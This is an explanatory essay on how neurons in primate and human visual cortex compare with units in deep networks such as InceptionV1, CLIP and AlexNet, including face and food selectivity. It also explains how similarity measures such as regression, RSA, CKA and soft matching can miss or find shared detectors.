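In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,224 neurons in two macaques viewing photographs, fitted a digital twin and synthesized a most exciting input for each neuron, without making any assumption about curves. Many of the synthesized images contain curved strokes or corners, while others show fur, grids, dots or patterns that resemble eyes. They showed one monkey the images for 55 of its neurons on the same day, and these evoked stronger responses than the best crops the twin could find among 5,000 photographs.

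Willeke and colleagues sorted the images for 889 well-predicted neurons into 17 groups and found that several look like families of units in InceptionV1's layer mixed3a, such as those for oriented fur, circles and boundaries. The parallel is attractive because mixed3a is also the layer with the high-low frequency detectors.

The method weakens this evidence, though. Unlike the twin of mouse V1, the V4 twin takes its features from ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify photographs, and models each neuron as a weighted combination of them. In the reviews that the journal eLife published with the paper, one reviewer asks whether ResNet is "just re-stating what it already knows", and another calls the argument possibly a bit circular. Both point out that Willeke and colleagues tried no other architecture. The journal's assessment describes the evidence as generally solid but asks for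 more controls on the modelling choices.

The synthesized images did excite the real neurons in the recordings, which answers part of this criticism. But a neuron can respond strongly to an image that includes features it doesn't need, and those features may come from the classifier. Rebuilding the twin with a core trained only on V4 responses, as Ding and colleagues did for the mouse, would show which of the 17 groups still appear.

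The evidence for curves is stronger than for fur or grids, because Pasupathy and Connor measured curvature tuning with designed shapes and without a neural network. The digital twins add evidence that curved elements also appear when nobody has put them into the stimuli.

The match may also depend on the network's task. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared 23 networks trained for different tasks and found that those trained to classify by content predicted V4 best. The task mattered less for V1, which is consistent with the fact that many different methods produce oriented edges. These results suggest that a network's resemblance to V4 is more informative about what it learned to do than its resemblance to V1.

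### Neighbouring neurons with similar preferences

Neurons in V4 with similar preferences tend to lie near one another. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2020) used optical imaging of the cortex's surface and reported patches less than a millimetre wide whose neurons prefer curved contours to straight ones. Within these patches, neurons that prefer circles cluster separately from those that prefer curves at a particular orientation. Immediate neighbours still differed a good deal in the exact shapes they preferred. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2020) described modules arranged from low to high curvature.

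*Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports that V4 has separate patches for curves and corners, and that smoothness is the main difference between the two preferences. InceptionV1's curve detectors similarly responded more strongly at every step as Cammarata and colleagues gradually rounded a drawn angle into an arc.

Surface imaging reveals little about whether the grouping continues deeper into the cortex. Willeke and colleagues tested this with probes that recorded along a line through most of the cortex's thickness. They showed 25 people two sets of nine synthesized images, one from neurons on a single probe track and one from neurons on different tracks, and asked which set looked more consistent. The observers picked the single-track set 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One reviewer worries that electrical signals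 shared along the probe could make neighbouring neurons look more alike than they are. Willeke and colleagues also cite a 2025 study with denser probes that found only sparse clusters for shape and texture, and no columns.

It is also uncertain whether the 17 groups are separate types. The main check was whether images within a group were more similar than images from different groups, according to the twin's predicted responses. They were, but groups made by cutting a smooth continuum into 17 pieces would pass the same test. A parallel study imaged V4 while monkeys viewed tens of thousands of photographs. It found patches for many kinds of features but placed them along a continuum, with localized shapes at one end.

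A trained network has no obvious equivalent of this map, because the order of the channels in a layer is arbitrary. The closest equivalent is the concentration of curve detectors in one branch of mixed3b. But InceptionV1's designers fixed the branches and their filter sizes in advance, and training only determined which features formed in each. The grouping in V4 must have some other cause, perhaps the advantage of short connections between neurons that work together.

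## Faces, people and object categories

Tests of high-level detectors mostly sort pictures into categories and compare the responses. Experimenters can vary the curvature of an outline or the fineness of a grating in measured steps, but there is no such scale between one actress and another, or between food and everything else. Comparing responses by category makes it easy to claim that a neuron and a network unit are similar. Both may prefer faces but depend on quite different things in the pictures, and a few dozen photographs may not show the difference.

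### Neurons that respond to one person

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes were in the hippocampus, the amygdala and two neighbouring areas, all in the medial temporal lobe. This region gets input from the last stages of the visual pathway, but it lies outside the visual cortex and has more to do with long-term memory.

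In the first session of each search, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview. The researchers identified the people and things whose pictures had made any cell fire, and returned with three to eight different pictures of each. The patient saw every picture six times, for one second each time, and pressed a key to report whether it contained a human face.

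One neuron in the hippocampus fired in response to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not significantly to any of the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. In a third recording, a small cluster of cells responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The cells may have responded to what the patient thought the building was, although the two buildings also look somewhat alike.

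To measure how well a cell separated one person from everything else, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the area under a curve of hits against false alarms. This area has a simple meaning. If $r_+$ is the response to a random picture of the person and $r_-$ the response to a random other picture, then

$$A=P(r_+>r_-)+\tfrac12 P(r_+=r_-)$$

A cell that always responds more to the person scores 1, and a cell that makes no distinction scores 0.5. Quian Quiroga and colleagues called a cell invariant if its score was higher than those of 99 random groupings of the same pictures. They made 993 recordings, 343 from single neurons and the rest from clusters. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 passed the test for invariance, with a median score of 0.94. Only eight responded selectively to a person or object and also to the matching written name.

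Each of these cells probably responds to several people or things, most of which were never on the screen. Quian Quiroga and colleagues infer this from having found any effective pictures in so short a time. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient recognizes 10,000 people and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. A search through 94 pictures would then find the right one for fewer than 1% of cells, but about 13% of the recordings showed a response to something. Choosing pictures to suit the patient improves the odds, but probably not by that much.

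### Multimodal units in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, combines an image network with a text network. It learned from pictures and captions on the internet to produce similar outputs for a picture and its own caption, and different outputs for mismatched pairs. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined units near the end of the image network. One responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, spiders, and the printed word "spider". For contrast, they show a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

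| | Human neurons | CLIP units |
|---|---|---|
| Site | medial temporal lobe, outside visual cortex | last convolutional layer of the image network |
| Stimuli | about 90 pictures per session, plus written names in most sessions | large image collections, synthesized images and pictures of English words |
| Selectivity | responsive cells fired to an average of 2.8% of the pictures | strongest for one subject, weaker for associated ones |
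| Response to text | eight of 132 responsive recordings, each to the matching name only | common, and often includes related words |
| Coverage of known people | unknown | most people the model recognizes have no unit of their own |

The captions probably explain much of the difference from InceptionV1. A photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and a poster with his name on it can all have his name in their captions, so training on captions, unlike training on ImageNet labels, favours a shared response to all three. Goh and colleagues also looked at an earlier version of CLIP that was trained to predict the text of captions instead of matching captions to pictures, and its features seemed similar. The captions may therefore matter more than how the model is trained on them. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reports multimodal units in a language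 model that was pretrained on text alone and then used to caption images.

Goh and colleagues judged 76% of 50 sampled units to be interpretable, mostly by looking at the inputs that activated them most, which shows little about the rest of a unit's range. They studied one unit, which responds most strongly to Donald Trump, more thoroughly by sorting about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it less, and its activation fell well below zero for photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues therefore think of such units as representing topics, and warn that calling them "concept neurons" can lead people to overinterpret them.

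Nobody knows whether the human neurons have a similar range of weaker associations. Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted a response only if it exceeded the cell's resting activity by five standard deviations, so they would have missed weak responses. The negative responses are even harder to compare, because Goh and colleagues measured them before rectification, and a neuron that hardly fires at rest can barely fire less.

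Text also affects CLIP in a way that has no obvious human parallel. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. The Halle Berry neuron also responded to a written name, but the patient presumably still knew that the screen showed words and not an actress, so that information must be somewhere else in the brain. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend to carry little sensory detail, and that a full memory combines their activity with details represented in the neocortex. CLIP has no similar source of detail to combine with the last layer of its image network, because its final output depends on whatever that layer passes on.

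CLIP can recognize some things without having a unit for them. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the model could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but a search found no San Francisco unit and no sensible combination of units such as "California" plus "city". Goh and colleagues did find units for other places, from whole hemispheres down to single cities, so a neuroscientist who looked only at single units could easily conclude that CLIP recognizes those places but not San Francisco. The human recordings could lead to the same sort of error, because surgeons chose the electrode sites and the researchers could test each patient on only a handful of subjects.

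The human neurons were discovered sixteen years before the CLIP units, but they don't seem to have guided the search in CLIP. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man unit while looking at images that strongly excite CLIP's units, and Nick Cammarata drew the connection to the human neurons. The human neurons and CLIP units like this one are similar in that they tolerate large changes in appearance. However, the neurons are in a memory region and CLIP was trained on language, so the similarity tells us little about whether brains and networks see in the same way.

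### Face-selective neurons and units

Some neurons in the visual pathway respond more to faces than to other objects. In monkeys they cluster in patches of inferotemporal cortex (IT), and humans have a comparable region called the fusiform face area. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reviews the conflicting evidence on whether this preference depends on experience. Monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face patches, and robust tuning to faces takes about a year to appear in infant monkeys. But people blind from birth also have face-selective regions.

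*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar division in artificial networks trained to recognize both faces and objects. The early stages handle both, while the final stages have separate parts for each. The training included face recognition, but the design had nothing specific to faces. As Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network". The result shows that learning to recognize faces can produce separate machinery for them, but not that this machinery appears without training that rewards face recognition.

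Kanwisher also concludes that the brain has a separate system for faces because an optimized solution has one. The experiment makes this a reasonable hypothesis. It also fits the order of discovery, since neuroscientists had known about the division for some twenty years before they used the network to ask why it exists. But the brain could have developed the same division for another reason, such as an inborn tendency to look at faces.

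Ablation evidence exists for category-selective units but is missing for high-low frequency detectors. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports the effects of silencing such units in a network trained by contrastive learning, which rewards similar outputs for things that belong together and needs no category labels. In general, the more strongly a category of images activated the face-selective units, the more silencing those units impaired the network's recognition of that category. The correlation between activation and the change in recognition was −0.61, and it stayed close to that when the researchers selected face units by a different rule. Silencing only the top 1% of face-selective units in each layer gave a correlation of −0.54.

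The researchers also tested whether face units form a chain, as curve detectors do in InceptionV1. They silenced the face-selective units in the first five layers and measured activity in the sixth, which they left intact. The sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply compared with its response to other categories. The early face units therefore provide input to the later ones, rather than merely sharing their preference for faces.

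Faces are a stronger match than high-low frequency detectors in one respect, because there is causal evidence from both neural networks and the brain. *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex* (Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher, 2022) cites studies of brain-damaged patients and of electrical stimulation showing that people need particular brain regions to perceive faces, scenes, bodies and words. *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) adds evidence from behaviour, reporting that networks trained on faces reproduce many of the classic effects that psychologists have measured in human face perception.

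### Face preferences without training

A preference for faces may not need training. Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, all in grey and matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In its last convolutional layer, an average of 250 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. Song, Baek and colleagues had made the same claim for a network with randomly permuted weights in a 2020 conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*. In the later study, they drew new random weights and varied their spread from 5% to 200% of the usual value, which had little effect on the number of face units.

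Baek and colleagues count each channel at each position as a separate unit, so the layer has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units, and the 250 face units are about 0.6% of them. They did not correct their statistical test for the number of units. At their threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 43 significant differences, roughly half of them in favour of faces. That would account for perhaps 22 of the 250 face units, so chance does not explain most of them.

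Several further tests support the finding that the units prefer faces. The units responded less to scrambled faces and to images that kept the texture of a face but not its arrangement, so individual eyes and mouths don't explain the preference. They responded more to four sets of new faces than to objects. They also kept their preference over a fairly wide range of positions, sizes and rotations, and responded less to upside-down faces, as face neurons in monkeys do. This inversion effect is a well-known sign of face processing, but it can evidently arise without learning.

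It is much less clear that these units are face detectors in any useful sense. In the set that Baek and colleagues analysed most closely, 465 units preferred faces, but 772 preferred horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. Finding units that prefer a category therefore doesn't show that the visual system is innately specialised for it.

A simpler explanation is that random filters respond unequally to any two sets of pictures whose layouts consistently differ. Upright faces of the same size have eyes, nose and mouth in nearly the same places, so averaging them gives a definite pattern, while averaging chairs of different designs gives something closer to a blur. A random filter that matches the average face will respond to most faces. Baek and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. They found selective units for only 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the more tightly the network's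 responses to a category clustered, the more units preferred it (correlation 0.59). They conclude that faces may not be special, and that the simple layout of faces could be why face neurons are easy to find.

The evidence that the units resemble monkey neurons is also mixed. Baek and colleagues call the units' average selectivity comparable to that of 158 neurons in monkey IT, and a rank-sum test found no significant difference (P = 0.08). But a second test, which compares the whole distributions, did find one (P = 0.0002), so the averages may be close even though the spread of selectivity across units differs.

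To test whether the random units carried useful information, Baek and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their responses. It separated faces from other images almost as well with the 465 face units as with all 43,264 units. However, a classifier trained only on units that preferred something else did about equally well. Information about faces was spread among selective units of every kind, so the face units had no special role in the task.

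After training on ImageNet with extra face images, the network had fewer face units than before training, but they were more selective, and the classifier detected faces better. Training on photographs without recognizable faces made the units less selective. So did training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains many faces but no category for them. This last result suggests that seeing faces is not enough to make the units more selective.

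These results suggest a compromise in the debate about experience: random wiring produces a weak preference, which experience then strengthens or removes. That would fit the results from monkeys raised without faces. It is only a possibility because, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge, AlexNet, unlike the brain, repeats the same weights at every position.

The untrained network is more useful as a baseline, like the random receptive fields of Pandey and colleagues. Random weights fell well short of the trained network for curvature, but for faces they produce units whose average selectivity is comparable to that of a monkey's neurons. Finding a few hundred face-selective units in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything brain-like. The separate late stages and the effects of silencing units are better evidence, because a statistical preference alone would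 not predict either.

### A food response in human visual cortex

Researchers found selectivity for food in the human brain by a method similar to the one that Schubert and colleagues used on the weights of InceptionV1. Khosla and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorization to the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs. The scanner measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. If $R_{v,i}$ is the response of voxel $v$ to image $i$, the factorization is

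$$R_{v,i}\approx\sum_c W_{v,c}\,P_{c,i},\qquad W_{v,c}\ge0,\quad P_{c,i}\ge0$$

Here $P_{c,i}$ is the response of component $c$ to the image, and $W_{v,c}$ is the component's share in the voxel. Ideally, each component corresponds to one population of neurons. The algorithm had no information about what the images showed or where the voxels were.

The usual way to find a selective region is to compare each voxel's responses to different categories. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, who analysed the same scans, score a voxel's selectivity as

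$$s=\frac{r_{\text{food}}-r_{\text{other}}}{|r_{\text{food}}|+|r_{\text{other}}|}$$

where $r_{\text{other}}$ is the response to the strongest other category. Suppose that half the neurons in a voxel respond only to food and the other half only to faces. The voxel responds equally to both, so $s$ is 0 and the voxel appears to have no preference, even though every neuron in it is selective. A factorization can separate the two populations if they are mixed in different proportions in other voxels.

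Five components were consistent across people. Four of them matched known preferences for scenes, faces, written text and bodies. The fifth, unexpectedly, responded to food. Khosla and colleagues found this component in four participants, then publicly registered their analysis and confirmed the finding in the other four. After the researchers removed the effects of colour, curvature and texture, the component's response had a correlation of 0.58 with how prominent people judged the food in a picture to be.

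They also used AlexNet to rule out simpler explanations. They paired food images with other images that produced similar activations in its last convolutional layer, and the food images still evoked a stronger response in every participant. In another test, they chose varied sets of food and non-food images that a linear classifier could barely tell apart using AlexNet's features, never scoring above 53%. The brain component still responded more to the food.

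Jain and colleagues located the response to food in two strips of cortex, one on either side of the fusiform face area. They then scanned new participants using grey pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds and found food-selective regions next to the face area in every participant. The position of these regions varied from person to person, which may be why earlier studies that averaged many brains mostly missed them.

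In *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), two of whom worked on the original study, estimated the component in six new people and tested it with new images. It again responded more to food in natural photographs, whether in colour or grey, and somewhat more to food in pictures of tabletops and similar scenes. But when they cut the objects out and put them on a white background, it did not respond more to food. They suggest that the response may depend on the surroundings and is not selective for food in general.

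This seems to conflict with the result Jain and colleagues got from grey pictures, which also had no natural surroundings, but the two studies measured different things. Jain and colleagues looked for any voxels that preferred food in those pictures, whereas Fang and colleagues tested a component they had estimated from natural photographs. Some voxels in the area could prefer isolated food without contributing much to the component. Scanning the same people with both sets of pictures would settle whether the findings conflict.

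Another possibility is that these regions respond to food, as they do to tools, because we grasp it and bring it towards ourselves. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues for this explanation, and points out that none of the three studies of the Natural Scenes Dataset reports a preference for tools, although the photographs include scissors and cutlery. Jain and colleagues still found the food regions after excluding pictures taken from within arm's reach, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because food photographed from farther away is still something people can grasp.

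The evidence for a matching component in networks is indirect. Khosla and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the brain component from features of CLIP's image network, and its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the measured responses. They ran it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the 1,000 with the highest predicted response all contained food. CLIP's features therefore contain enough information to reproduce the component. This does not show that food is a natural division within CLIP, because the fit to the brain data determined how to combine the features, and a fit to other data could combine them to predict many other things.

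A more direct test would be to factorize a network's own responses to the same photographs, without using any brain data. If food came out as one of a few main components, the network itself would have the same division. The best comparison would be between CLIP and a network trained without labels or captions, since people often mention food when they caption photographs. A food component in the second network would suggest that the photographs alone are enough to produce it. If only CLIP had one, it might come more from what people choose to write about.

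Studying monkeys could be another way to separate the explanations. The McGovern Institute's *These neurons have food on the brain* (2022) says the researchers do not know whether other animals have neurons that respond to food, and notes that monkeys do not give food the cultural meaning that humans do. But monkeys grasp and eat food, so a similar response in their cortex would fit an explanation based on action or nutrition better than one based on culture.

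## Measures of similarity between whole representations

Studies of single detectors leave out most of a network layer and most of a brain area. Many researchers instead compare all the units in a layer with all the neurons they have recorded. They show both systems the same $M$ images and put the responses into two tables with one row per image. Table $X$ has a column for each unit, and table $Y$ has a column for each neuron or, in brain scans, each voxel. A similarity measure reduces the two tables to one score. Several popular measures can give a perfect score to two systems that have no detector in common.

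### An example with no shared detector

Suppose each image has a left and a right half, each half contains either fine or coarse pattern, and the four combinations are equally common. System A has two texture units. Unit $a_1$ gives 1 if the left half is fine and −1 if it is coarse, and $a_2$ does the same for the right half. System B has two units that combine these signals:

$$b_1=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b_2=\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2}$$

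| Left half | Right half | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | fine | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| fine | coarse | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| coarse | fine | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| coarse | coarse | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Unit $b_1$ measures how fine the image is overall. Unit $b_2$ is the toy high-low frequency detector on a different scale and without rectification. Every unit of system A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit of system B, so no unit in either system has a close counterpart in the other.

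If we plot the four images as points, with one axis for each unit, they form a square in both systems. The squares differ only by a rotation of 45 degrees and a reflection. Many measures are designed to ignore such differences, because a later stage that takes weighted sums could get the same signals from either system. Ignoring them is reasonable when comparing what information the systems contain, but not when comparing which detectors they have.

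### Regression from units to neurons

Linear regression predicts a neuron's responses, $y$, from a weighted sum of all the units:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\;\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,\qquad \text{score}=\mathrm{corr}\big(y_{\text{test}},\,X_{\text{test}}\hat w\big)$$

The penalty λ keeps the regression weights small. Researchers fit the weights on some images, compute the score on others and average it over neurons. In 2014, Yamins, Hong and colleagues used regression to compare macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex with networks trained to categorize objects. Brain-Score ranks networks by their similarity to the brain on a set of neural and behavioural benchmarks. Researchers also use Brain-Score to choose networks for further study, as in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*.

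In the example, regression from A to B gives a perfect score because $b_2$ is exactly $0.71a_1-0.71a_2$. System A has no boundary detector, but the fitted weights combine its two texture units to make one. If $b_2$ is rectified, so that it responds only when the left side is fine and the right side coarse, the best weighted sum of A's units still has a correlation of 0.82 with it. That would be an excellent score for real neurons; the median for the digital twins of mouse V1 was 0.71, even after correcting for noise.

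Regression also tests prediction in only one direction, here from A to B. If we add a third unit to A that responds to colour, the score stays perfect even though nothing in B depends on colour. Predicting A from B would reveal the difference, because no combination of $b_1$ and $b_2$ predicts the colour unit.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar published such a reverse test of image networks in March 2026. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), they recorded from 288 sites in the IT of two macaques, using 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings. The networks predicted the recordings fairly well, but the recordings predicted many of the networks' features poorly. Each monkey's recordings predicted the other's, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Giving a network more capacity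 improved its predictions of the neurons but made the reverse predictions worse.

In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, Kar concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly with internal strategies that the brain may not use. A feature that activity at the 288 recording sites cannot predict could still exist elsewhere in the brain. However, the network features that did correspond to the recordings better predicted how people and monkeys performed, which suggests that the other features are less relevant to biological vision.

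A regression score also depends on how strongly the network represents each signal. For a direction in the space of responses that is uncorrelated with the others and has variance $v$ over $n$ images, the penalty multiplies the ordinary regression weight by

$$\frac{nv}{nv+\lambda}$$

With 1,000 images and λ = 1,000, this factor is 0.9 for a variance of 9 and 0.09 for a variance of 0.1. Suppose a neuron depends equally on two directions. If both have a variance of 9, their weights shrink equally and the correlation stays at 1. If one has a variance of 9 and the other 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.77, although the network still contains all the information needed to predict the neuron.

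With unlimited noiseless recordings, researchers could avoid this by setting λ close to zero. Real recordings are short and noisy, so two networks with the same information can get different scores. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) analyzes regression scores using the spectrum, the list of these variances.

### Distances between images

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis in 2008. It requires no fitted weights. For each system, the researcher calculates how differently it responds to every pair of images, and then correlates the two lists of differences:

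$$D^X_{ij}=\|x_i-x_j\|,\qquad \mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of all the units' responses to image $i$. A thousand images give 499,500 pairs. Neither list of pairwise values refers to particular units or neurons, so the method can compare systems of any size. For example, *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* compares the layers of AlexNet with three face patches in the macaque, using faces of different people from different angles.

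Rotating a square doesn't change the distances between its corners, so systems A and B get a score of 1. Another common measure of difference, one minus the correlation between the two lists of responses, can change slightly under rotation, but it still doesn't compare individual units.

Two systems can get a high score on real photographs without using the same features. If the photographs show insects on green leaves and cars on grey roads, a system that responds to shape and one that responds only to colour will both group the insects together and the cars together. The distances between images in the two systems will therefore be strongly correlated. Adding green cars and grey insects would lower the correlation. The score therefore depends on whether the researcher chose images that separate features which usually occur together.

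Researchers can also fit weights before they compare the distances. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* weights the principal components within each layer, and then the layers themselves, to match the distances in human IT. Fitting makes the comparison more flexible, which brings back some of the ambiguity of regression.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). After subtracting each unit's average response, its linear version is

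$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in a table. The numerator therefore adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a geometric interpretation. Each system has a table of the similarities between images, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables.

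*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that CKA is unaffected by rotating all the units or scaling them by the same factor. It does change if some directions are stretched more than others. The score for A and B is again 1. A system C with units $a_1$ and $3a_2$ has both of A's detectors, one of them with three times the response, but the CKA between A and C is only 0.78. Neither a high nor a low CKA therefore shows whether two systems have the same detectors.

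CKA also depends on the number of images. For two tables of independent random noise, each with $n$ units and $m$ images, the expected CKA is roughly $n/(m+n)$. With 1,000 units, that is 0.91 for 100 images and 0.09 for 10,000. Brain recordings often have few images, so an uncorrected score can be high even when the systems have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

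A shape distance measures how far apart two systems remain after the best possible rotation:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\;\|X-YQ\|_F$$

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections $Q$. The researcher first subtracts the averages and scales each table to the same overall size. The result is the Procrustes distance, which is 0 for A and B. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) extends the approach to a family of distances that obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from one system to another is never more than the distance by way of a third. A researcher can therefore place many networks and brain areas on one map. The family has an adjustable whitening step that evens out the variances, as *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) explains. This makes the distance less sensitive to stretching.

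### Matching individual units

To find shared detectors, a measure has to keep the units separate while allowing for their arbitrary order. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks and looked for one-to-one matches between their units. They also looked for single units that correspond to small groups, and for groups that correspond to groups. The best-match correlation is a simple score in the same spirit:

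$$s_{\text{best}}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{i=1}^{N_x}\max_j\;\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the column for unit $i$, and $N_x$ is the number of units in $X$. The researcher finds each unit's correlation with the most similar unit in the other system, then averages these correlations. For A and B the result is 0.71, so this score detects the mismatch that all the population measures miss.

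The score has a weakness when the two systems differ in size, because a large enough network layer can look similar to almost anything. Khosla and Williams (2023) give an example with three systems in *Soft Matching Distance*. X and Y each have three units, none of which resembles any unit in the other system, and Z contains copies of all six. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so X and Y each score 1 with Z, although they score 0 with each other.

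Large layers also produce more accidental matches. Even if the 22,096 AlexNet units that Pospisil and colleagues measured had been independent noise, the best of them would have reached a correlation of about 0.2 with a given neuron across 362 shapes. Choosing the match on one set of images and scoring it on another keeps accidental matches from inflating the score.

Khosla and Williams address the difference in size with soft matching, which divides each unit's weight among several partners if necessary:

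$$s_{\text{soft}}(X,Y)=\max_{P\ge0}\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j),\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1{N_x},\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1{N_y}$$

The two constraints give every unit in a system the same total weight, all of which must go to units in the other system. When Khosla and Williams compare X with Z, each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can take only 1/6. The other half of the weight has to go to unrelated units, so the score is 0.5. When the two systems have equal numbers of units, soft matching gives the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

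The table compares the measures on the invented systems.

| Measure | A and B: no shared detector | A and C: both detectors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 1 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 1 | 0.56 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.46 |
| Best-match correlation | 0.71 | 1 |
| Soft-matching correlation | 0.71 | 1 |

Three of the four population measures score the pair with no shared detector as more similar than the pair that shares both detectors. The fourth, regression, scores the two pairs the same. Only the matching scores rank the pair that shares both detectors as more similar, which is the right order for this purpose.

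A matching score is still an average over a whole population. High-low frequency detectors make up only 6% of mixed3a, so the average would be at most 0.06 higher if all of them had perfect counterparts in the mouse than if none did. The layer's overall score therefore shows little about this family, and a researcher would have to report its matches separately.

Khosla and Williams applied soft matching to Natural Scenes Dataset brain scans of four people who each saw the same 1,000 photographs three times. They compared four image classifiers with three parts of the visual cortex: the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, and the dorsal and lateral streams, which researchers associate with action and social perception. Regression ranked the comparisons similarly throughout. Under soft matching, the classifiers fitted the ventral stream best, and the convolutional networks fitted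 it better than transformers, a newer type of network.

These results agree with what neuroscientists expected, which Khosla and Williams count in favour of their measure. The agreement is encouraging, but a measure can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Soft matching here also pairs units with voxels, not with single neurons. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, take another approach that is sensitive to individual axes, breaking each system's responses into sparse components. They also report clearer differences between the visual pathways than population geometry shows.

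### Whether the axes themselves recur

Each unit or neuron defines an axis in the space of responses. If only the population matters, the choice of axes is arbitrary, and two systems should match no better with their own axes than with randomly rotated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes privileged if something encourages features to line up with them, but notes that features often don't line up even then.

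A network without rectification has no reason to prefer particular axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and nothing between them. For any rotation $Q$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{\mathsf T})(QW_1)$$

so the rotated network gives exactly the same output. Rectification breaks this symmetry because it acts on each axis separately. Rectifying and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first.

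Khosla and Williams tested the axes of trained networks by rotating one system a little at a time and recalculating the match:

$$s(\alpha)=s_{\text{soft}}(XQ^{\alpha},\,Y),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

At α = 0 the units are unchanged, and at α = 1 the rotation $Q$ is complete. CKA and the Procrustes distance are the same at every α. With 256 uncorrelated units of equal variance, a random rotation would typically reduce a unit's best match from perfect to about 0.2.

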